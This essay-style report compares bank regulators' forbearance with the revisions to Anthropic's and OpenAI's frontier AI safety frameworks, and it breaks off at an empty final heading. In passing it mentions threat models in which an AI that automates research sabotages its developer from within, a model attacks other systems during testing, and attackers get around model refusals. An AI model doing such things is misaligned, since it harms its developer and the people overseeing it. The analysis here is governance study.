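The Commission's adjustments to the market risk rules were competition in laxity rather than forbearance, because no bank was about to fail the new rules. The Commission was open about its motive. In the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, the commissioner responsible, Maria Luís Albuquerque, said that Europe's banks "must be able to compete on equal terms with their international peers".

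That argument has some force. If a strict European rule only moves a trade from Paris to New York, the EU loses the business and the world's banks are no safer. The EU has applied the rest of the latest Basel standards since January 2025 and delayed only the trading rules, which cover the most mobile business. But Canada and Japan had applied those rules by mid-2024 without waiting for the United States. Leniency may now spread to countries that have already applied them. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and the Swiss bank UBS think their regulators could still follow the softer American rules.

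The American rules were not yet final at the start of December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote that month, according to Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026). In Europe, Parliament and the Council had three months, which they could extend to six, to object to the June act. The European Banking Authority (EBA) advised national supervisors not to prioritise enforcing the new boundary between trading assets and other assets. A&O Shearman's *EBA no-action letter and technical considerations* (2026) adds that the Commission plans to propose legislation in early 2027.

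A final American rule may not bring Europe back to the international standard. Wilkes reports in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (2026) that the Commission is planning permanent changes to keep a level playing field with the United States. By December the Commission was likely to drop one of the rebates from its final reforms, but dealers were asking for a new allowance for diversification, according to Wilkes's *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (2026).

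### The same banks under state and federal examiners

One way to reduce such pressure is to give the decision to a supervisor with less to gain from pleasing the bank. It is hard to test whether this works, because banks choose their licences and a lenient agency may attract weak banks. A simple comparison of two agencies would then not separate the effect of the supervisor from the quality of its banks.

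*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; final version published in 2014) avoids this problem. A state-licensed bank has two supervisors, its state agency and either the FDIC or the Federal Reserve. The two take turns examining many of these banks, with an examination every 12 or 18 months. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* describes the sample as state banks with less than $10 billion in assets, examined between 1996 and 2010. The study left out nationally licensed banks because only the OCC examines them.

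Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5. Suppose a bank gets a 2 from the state examiner, then a 3 from the federal examiner, and then the same two ratings again in the same order. The bank's condition might have changed each time, but across thousands of examinations, banks would not keep getting worse just before the federal examiner's turn. The schedule is fixed in advance, so neither the bank nor the examiners can arrange for the more lenient one to come when trouble starts. Each bank is in effect compared with itself, so the supervisor is the most likely cause of any consistent difference.

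*Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation*, Seru's summary of a study he co-wrote, reports that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. The difference also affected the banks' accounts, which showed worse loans and lower profits under federal examiners.

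The study also found more bank failures in states whose examiners were especially lenient compared with the federal ones. This is weaker evidence that leniency does damage, because the rotation doesn't make the states themselves comparable. A state with a depressed economy could have both lenient examiners and more failures. But Correia and colleagues used the same rotation to study the 2008 crisis and found that failures cost the insurance fund less when a federal examiner happened to come first.

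It is less clear why state examiners were more lenient. The 2012 version by Agarwal and colleagues attributed some of the differences between states to the banking industry's influence. The published version put more weight on state examiners' concern for the local economy and, to some extent, on their smaller resources. It found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. State agencies also usually depend on fees from the banks they license, whereas the FDIC and the Federal Reserve don't charge these banks for examinations. The gap may therefore reflect how the agencies are funded as well as their distance from the banks.

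### Elections and the number of weak banks

Politicians can also delay a closure, as Liu and Ngo found in the United States and Brown and Dinç found in emerging markets. About a quarter of the large private banks in Brown and Dinç's 2005 study failed during seven years of the 1990s. Governments delayed closures before elections, even after Brown and Dinç allowed for the state of the economy, each bank's finances and lasting differences between countries. They also allowed for early elections, since a government might call one while its banks look healthy. Some apparent waves of bank failures were therefore probably closures that governments had put off until after the vote.

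Brown and Dinç studied the same countries in *Too Many to Fail?* (2011) and found that a government was also less likely to close a failing bank when the rest of the banking system was weak, as Acharya and Yorulmazer's model predicts. The effect was stronger for large banks and for governments with large budget deficits. The deficit result suggests that some governments, like the insurer of the American S&Ls, also lacked the money to act.

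A more distant supervisor could reduce the pressure from elections but not the pressure from a weak banking system. An official who answers to voters in several countries, or to none directly, has less reason to worry about the date of any one election. But if closing ten banks at once would cause a panic, an official in a distant capital has the same reason to hold back as a local one. A backstop does more than distance to solve that problem.

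### The European Central Bank takes over the largest banks

In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of about 120 of the euro area's largest banking groups from national supervisors, who kept direct responsibility for the smaller ones. One reason for the change was that national supervisors had often been reluctant to expose losses that their own governments would have to cover. *Multinational Banks and Supranational Supervision*, a theoretical paper, gives another reason. When a bank operates in several countries, national supervisors who fail to coordinate monitor it too little, and a common supervisor can correct this.

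Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, tested the effect of the move to ECB supervision by comparing banks that lent to the same firm. Large banks often use their own models to estimate the risk of a loan, and supervisors must approve those models. Suppose two banks have each lent 100 to the same firm, and each needs capital of 4 for the loan. If one bank moves to the ECB and its requirement rises to 4.8 while the other's stays at 4, the firm's condition can't explain the difference.

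They found that banks under the ECB had to increase their capital for the same borrowers, compared with banks under national supervision. National supervisors had given larger banks preferential treatment, and the ECB removed it. The comparison accounts for differences between borrowers better than differences between banks, since the ECB took over large banks and left small ones under national supervision. Still, one would expect supervisors to give large banks preferential treatment if they were protecting the most important banks in their countries.

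### The costs of distance

The ECB treated banks more equally, but Haselmann and colleagues found that banks' risk models lost information under central supervision. After years of dealing with a firm, a bank may know that the firm is safer or riskier than its accounts suggest. A local supervisor may be able to tell whether the bank's judgement is honest, while a distant one has more reason to insist on a standard method. That makes it harder for the bank to understate a risk, but its capital may also match its real risks less closely.

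Haselmann and colleagues report in their abstract that stricter supervision of large banks also shifted particularly risky activity. If that activity ends up at smaller banks, national supervisors are again responsible for it. The theoretical paper on multinational banks describes another way banks can adapt. A bank can expand abroad through a subsidiary, which is a separate company with its own capital, or through a branch, which is legally part of the parent. Common supervision encourages branches, which puts more of the burden on the home country's deposit insurer. In some cases it discourages banks from expanding abroad at all.

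A distant supervisor still needs help from local ones. The ECB's teams include national staff, and heads of national agencies sit on its supervisory board. Before ECB supervision began, Tröger (2013), in *The Single Supervisory Mechanism*, warned that its design relied too much on strong tools for disciplining national supervisors who had become too close to their banks, and too little on positive incentives. Officials who know a bank well can be slow to share what they know if doing so can only hurt them.

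The effect on sound borrowers is harder to measure. State examiners' concern for the local economy may be an excuse for protecting banks, but it may also reflect knowledge of what happens to a town when its bank stops lending. Some sound borrowers probably lost credit under the stricter supervision that Correia and colleagues studied.

Supervisors can also face political pressure when decisions move to a higher level. The senators who met regulators about Lincoln Savings and the congressman who intervened for AmTrust were dealing with federal agencies. In Europe, the ECB can treat large banks from different countries alike, but it doesn't write the capital rules it applies. Wilkes's *EBA brainstorming ways to make capital rules competitive* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the EBA was preparing advice on future revisions to the rules and aimed to give it before the end of the year.

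## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Even a bank supervisor that competes with other supervisors to attract banks applies its rules to companies it doesn't run. But Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote its own Responsible Scaling Policy, decides whether its models have reached a threshold, and can change the policy by a board vote. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the directors, but it doesn't need their consent.

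Anthropic published the policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists every revision.

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Wider competitor clause, less prescriptive tests and safeguards |
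| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | More thresholds, but no promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard covers fewer insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Pause commitment ends, risk reports and a roadmap begin |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Two thresholds redefined, more power for the trust |

### The pause commitment and its exceptions

Under the 2023 policy, a model with certain dangerous abilities needed a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. Anthropic explained that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if models improve faster than the safeguards, according to a comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term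 Benefit Trust*, a post on the AI safety forum LessWrong.

The 2023 policy had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic said it could imagine loosening its restrictions in that case, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case publicly as far as possible. Competition from an ordinary commercial rival would hardly have qualified.

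In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader competitor clause, a provision that ties a developer's safeguards to what its rivals do. Under it, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer had passed or was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own marginal risk, the risk its models added to what already existed, would then be small. If it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI later adopted a competitor clause too.

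Each developer's marginal risk can be small even when the total risk is large. Suppose five developers sell equally dangerous models. If one withdrew its model, an attacker could use any of the other four, so each developer can truthfully claim a marginal risk near zero, even though withdrawing all five models would remove the danger.

Anthropic described version 2.0 as more flexible but kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It also extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that its latest tests under the old rule finished three days late and that some lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and said the short interval had led to rushed work. That explanation is plausible, and Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, but it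 still responded to a missed deadline by allowing itself more time.

Version 2.1 dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. Anthropic said the promise was needlessly complex because dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

### The security standard of May 2025

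On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3. Part of that standard concerns theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards.

Eight days earlier, version 2.2 of the policy had narrowed the list of thieves Anthropic had to guard against. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote.

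Anthropic argues in the changelog that these insiders have little effect on the dangers ASL-3 addresses. It expected harm from biological weapons to come from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and thought a trick that defeats the safeguards was more likely to lead to this than theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. For models that automate AI research, it worried that the model would sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

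That reasoning may well be right, but the timing is a reason for suspicion. Anthropic doesn't say in the changelog whether it could have met the earlier standard. If it could not, the revision let it pass without a waiver, as the relaxed accounting rules did for weak banks. On the other hand, a company determined to escape the standard could have declared the model safe, whereas Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution before it was sure that the model had reached the threshold.

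### What changed in version 3.0

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of what its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do.

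Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons and promised to maintain or improve them. It also kept several procedural duties. An officer remains responsible for the policy, staff can report violations anonymously, and no employment agreement may stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. An outside party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

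The safeguards for more capable models became recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, a developer whose models can dramatically speed up AI research should make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states can't steal the weights. It should also show that malicious insiders, including its chief executive, can't use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself planned ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and central records of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble.

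Anthropic also added new disclosure duties. Every three to six months it must publish a risk report that estimates the danger remaining after its safeguards and explains why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic argues that its own marginal risk is low while the industry's total risk is high, the report must compare it with its rivals, and both the board and the trust must approve. An external reviewer with no financial interest in the company must examine the report if it covers models past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer publishes its conclusions but can't stop a release.

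A separate roadmap sets targets with deadlines, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments. One was to build an internal system by January 2027 that finds ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do the same. Anthropic finished the system in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The roadmap has produced some real work, although Anthropic chooses the goals and judges whether it has met them.

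### When a competitor's conduct requires delay

Appendix A of version 3.0 contains three commitments that depend on competitors. "Highly capable" there means past the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
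| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to have highly capable models, and one rival is careless. People most fear a race in this situation, but Anthropic wouldn't have to delay under either of the first two rows, because it doesn't have a clear lead and not every competitor is safe.

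The burden of proof has also shifted. In 2024, Anthropic had to find that a rival was endangering the world before it could loosen its safeguards. Since February 2026, the policy has required Anthropic to wait only if it has strong evidence that it holds a safe lead or that its rivals are being careful, though it can still choose to wait in other cases.

### Anthropic's and Karnofsky's argument

Anthropic's main premise is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the one that paused loses influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

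The premise is an example of competition in laxity, but it doesn't by itself justify version 3.0. Anthropic conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". The 2024 clause already let Anthropic respond if a careless rival pulled ahead.

Anthropic's other premise is that one company may be unable to meet the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic (2026) cites the research organisation RAND, which says that security against top-priority attacks by the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that governments would help by the time models were dangerous enough to need such safeguards, but says that politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It could have made the later safety levels easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

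Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). One of his arguments is that a company's staff have a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so forces the company to stop. Bank supervisors had a similar reason not to recognise a bank as insolvent when doing so obliged them to close it.

The evidence was ambiguous enough to allow such a bias. Anthropic found that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong claim that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for automating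 AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like.

That date also matters for deciding whether the change was forbearance. Anthropic said it hadn't reached the limit, but it was close enough to have trouble telling whether it had. It said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

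The last premise is that honesty requires Anthropic to say so if it would not stop while its rivals went on. Karnofsky points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that the text had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. People had nevertheless got the impression that Anthropic was making commitments it could not back out of.

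Honesty is a good reason to correct a false impression, but it doesn't solve time inconsistency. In Kydland and Prescott's example, people build more houses on the flood plain when the government truthfully admits it will build levees. A credible promise to pause gives a company a reason to finish its safeguards early, and Anthropic credits the old policy with making it develop better ones. The new roadmap puts less pressure on the company, since missing a goal would cause some embarrassment but no lost sales.

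### The people who had relied on the pledge

A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled asking Anthropic employees whether the company had broken an earlier promise not to push AI capabilities forward. Almost all had replied that any such promise was vague, but that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The commenter said Karnofsky was an exception and had been clear and consistent in their conversations. Someone else disputed this, noting that Karnofsky had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

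Both sides can be right, because the written policy always allowed revisions but employees described it as firmer than it was. People who trusted Anthropic because of its policy had no contract to sue on, unlike the firms that took over failing S&Ls.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that leading the industry on safety makes a company safe enough. Anthropic describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which its good practices put pressure on rivals to copy them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate and objects that the company also speeds up the race to build more powerful AI. He credits Anthropic with sometimes doing the right thing even when this hurts the company, but says it doesn't always do so.

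Mowshowitz also doubts that the trust could restrain the company's owners. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), an analysis of the company's share prospectus, he concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. This weakness would matter under version 3.0 because the trust's approval is one of the few checks on a decision to proceed on grounds of marginal risk.

GovAI, which researches AI governance, gave a mixed assessment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Its researchers thought that risk reports and the roadmap would increase transparency, though both rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. They preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that nobody would keep, but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They thought the net effect would depend on how Anthropic applied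 the new rules and how its rivals responded.

### The amendments and the threshold Anthropic crossed

Anthropic amended version 3.0 four times in its first five months. In April it clarified that it could pause even when the policy didn't require it. Later that month it gave the trust power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old test was whether a model could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new test is whether a model can replace the scarce specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit for weapons that could do damage comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.

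Anthropic changed its threshold for automating AI research twice. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, AI improves ninefold. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement.

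Version 3.0 didn't make clear whether the doubling applied to AI progress or to researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified progress, and in July it added that progress must actually accelerate. If progress would have slowed to half its old speed without AI tools, and the tools only restore the old speed, the threshold isn't met even though AI has doubled the pace. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect AI improving itself at an increasing rate, which a steady trend doesn't show.

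The July amendment took effect on the 8th, one week before the cut-off date for models in Anthropic's next risk report. The evaluator METR, which had access to an unredacted version of that report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, while Anthropic had publicly described it only as less than 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July.

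So the new system let an outsider disagree with Anthropic in public before the policy required any external review. But readers couldn't fully check the disagreement, because Anthropic had redacted some of its forecasts, saying they could help competitors.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the law required it to tell investors about risks. On 2 November it warned that it might soon meet the threshold. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company also warned it might rewrite the policy. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what current ones had done.

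The declaration fits Karnofsky's argument about incentives, since Anthropic made it after such a declaration had stopped triggering an automatic pause. Without that pause, the declaration also had much milder consequences for the company. Anthropic said it was still evaluating what the declaration implied. The shares went on sale on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. On 18 November, the center had published a statement, now signed by more than 1,000 people, criticising Anthropic's risk-taking.

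Anthropic then slowed down anyway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but described steps that Anthropic was taking alone. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

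Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay weakens the claim that competition keeps a company from slowing down alone, at least for short delays. Investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic for it. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

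Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is therefore less than a quarter of what it considers right for the industry, as one would expect from a company that worries about its rivals. Because these steps are voluntary, Anthropic can shorten or end them without amending anything.

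### The refusal that held

In the same period, Anthropic kept another promise despite serious consequences. It wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed the dispute among the risks to investors in its October prospectus.

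The government had made two designations under different laws, and courts have ruled differently on them. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

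Anthropic's collective-action argument can't explain why this promise held and the pause commitment didn't, because the argument could have justified weakening both. If the Pentagon can buy another company's model for the same purposes, Anthropic's refusal may do little to prevent those uses, just as a pause may do little if rivals keep training.

This explanation is inferred from two promises by one company. The limits on military use were simple enough that Anthropic could tell whether it was giving way without measuring anything, whereas it needed disputed tests to tell whether a model had reached a threshold in the scaling policy. The Pentagon also made its demand openly, so conceding would have been a single public act that employees and customers could hold against the company. Anthropic changed the scaling policy without anyone outside the company having to ask, in nine versions over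 almost three years, and each time it gave a reason that sounded sensible.

Refusing the Pentagon also put less of Anthropic's business at risk than an open-ended pause would have. The refusal threatened sales to one group of customers, and the company could keep developing models. A pause would have weakened its position with every customer, and the loss would have grown for as long as the pause lasted. The six-week delay is consistent with this, because Anthropic chose its length and knew roughly how much it would lose.

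## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 to 2026

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, OpenAI still had one. Its Preparedness Framework required it to halt development of any model that reached the highest danger level until it had specified suitable safeguards. That August, OpenAI's tests suggested that a new model, Astra, might have reached that level.

OpenAI wrote the framework for itself and can change it. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews each model's test results and recommends what to do, but the chief executive or a delegate can decide without the group. The board of directors can reverse their decision.

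### What High and Critical require

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical for each type of risk, once without safeguards and once with them. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only the high and critical levels.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
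| High | No release until safeguards bring the rating down to medium | No release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Critical | No further development, except to improve safety, until safeguards bring the rating down to high | No further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are feasible |
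| Careless rivals | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards under certain conditions |

Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI was to run the same tests on a model before and after adding safeguards. For example, a model that could carry out a cyberattack by itself might rate high at first. If OpenAI then trained it to refuse such requests and it rated medium, OpenAI could release it. But an attacker who got around the refusals could still use the model for cyberattacks.

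In 2025 OpenAI called this method flawed. It now lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It then assesses how well each safeguard works. This is a better way to find weak safeguards, but a model's risk no longer has to fall to a particular level. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman found the new structure more sensible than the old one, but wrote that the sections on safeguards generally didn't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

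Some of the changes made the framework stricter. In 2023, one way for a model to rate Critical for cyberattacks was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". Since 2025, it has been enough to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which a model will manage sooner. OpenAI later rated Astra Critical on evidence of this kind. Under the old wording, OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short.

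Other changes loosened the framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from it and dropped the yearly safety drills. It made these changes when its models were close to one of the framework's thresholds. In April 2025 it wrote that its models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks but soon would be, and by June they were approaching the High threshold for biology. The revised framework still required safeguards for models that reached that threshold. The clearest loosening was the new provision about rivals.

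### OpenAI's competitor clause

Under this clause, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

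The last condition stops two developers from undercutting each other in turn, but it still lets developers weaken their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful one. Suppose five developers each block 95% of attempts to misuse their models, and a newcomer blocks 40%. All five could drop to 41% and still be more protective than the newcomer. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent this, but OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase.

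Rivals' conduct can also affect a decision without this clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI does not promise to announce when this has changed a decision.

### Marginal risk across the industry

In the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found similar language in the frameworks of at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published one. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

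The provisions vary in strength. Meta applies its highest threshold only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that matches one already available may not reach it. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but can still relax security for a model if public models with weaker security are at least as capable. Amazon and Microsoft compare their models with existing tools, which may or may not include rivals' models.

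Comparing a new model with what already exists can let risk build up even if every developer is honest. Suppose the total risk from AI starts at 100, and each release may raise it by up to 10% of its current level. The table compares this rule with one that caps the total at 10% above the starting level.

| Releases | Total risk if each may add 10% | Total risk under a fixed cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
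| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 110 |
| 5 | 161 | 110 |
| 10 | 259 | 110 |

After ten releases, the total has grown by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, although no developer has added more than 10%. Under the fixed cap, the second developer would have to offset any risk it added. The numbers are invented, and real risks are much harder to measure. Measurement errors make the problem worse if developers tend to underestimate the risk their own models add.

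Williams and colleagues call this gradual build-up a "boiling frog" effect. They also describe a sudden version, in which one developer drops its safeguards and several others use their clauses at the same time.

The defence of these clauses is the same one Anthropic gave for its own, that one developer's restraint may remove little risk. Suppose 100 people try to use a model for cyberattacks. The developer blocks all of them, but 90 get the same help from a less careful rival. The safeguards have prevented only 10 attacks, while people who defend computer systems have faced delays and refused requests.

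That argument is strongest for attackers who can easily switch models and weaker for accidents, such as bad medical advice, because the number of accidents depends on how many people use unsafe models. Two models can also be more dangerous together than either is alone. And if a model might attack other systems while its developer is testing it, a rival's carelessness does not reduce that danger.

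A developer would also struggle to show that its rival was careless. Williams and colleagues point out that it would have to assess the rival's model and safeguards from outside, when companies find it hard to assess even their own. Some safeguards are invisible to users, and companies keep others secret. A developer that wants to cut costs could therefore easily conclude that its rival is worse.

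### How outside reviewers rate the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. The reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

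Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. They relied on public material and a survey that five companies answered. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute published only the average of their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind came next with a C each.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral, the French company that came last, objected that the method penalises developers who let customers run and modify their models.

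These objections affect the grades more than the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can check that finding by comparing the old and new policies. But the comparison is mixed for OpenAI, whose 2025 framework still requires a halt at Critical. The case that OpenAI weakened its pledge rests largely on the competitor clause and the vaguer test of whether safeguards are good enough.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "may consider". The table shows these scores alongside the AI Safety Index's separate grades for safety frameworks.

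| Company | Score from Stelling and colleagues (%) | Index grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | B− |
| OpenAI | 33 | C+ |
| G42 | 24 | Not graded |
| Meta | 21 | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | C |
| Microsoft | 18 | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18 | Not graded |
| xAI | 16 | D |
| NVIDIA | 16 | Not graded |
| Magic | 11 | Not graded |
| Naver | 10 | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8 | Not graded |

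The two columns don't measure quite the same thing. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, while the Index took account of the version that ended the pause commitment. Both assessments also involve judgement. Stelling and colleagues did their work at SaferAI, which had helped G42 write its framework.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since the other industries had decades to develop their practices. But most companies could promise much more by using provisions that already exist. A company that copied the best one on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

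Stelling and colleagues also describe a change at xAI that looks like forbearance. The company's draft framework included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber capability. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. xAI broke no rule, because it had never formally adopted the draft, but the timing suggests that Grok 4's results may have influenced the change.

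Scores like these measure companies' written policies. A company can score well and then ignore its policy, or write a vague policy and behave cautiously. Checking whether a threshold constrains a developer requires looking at a model that reaches it.

### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

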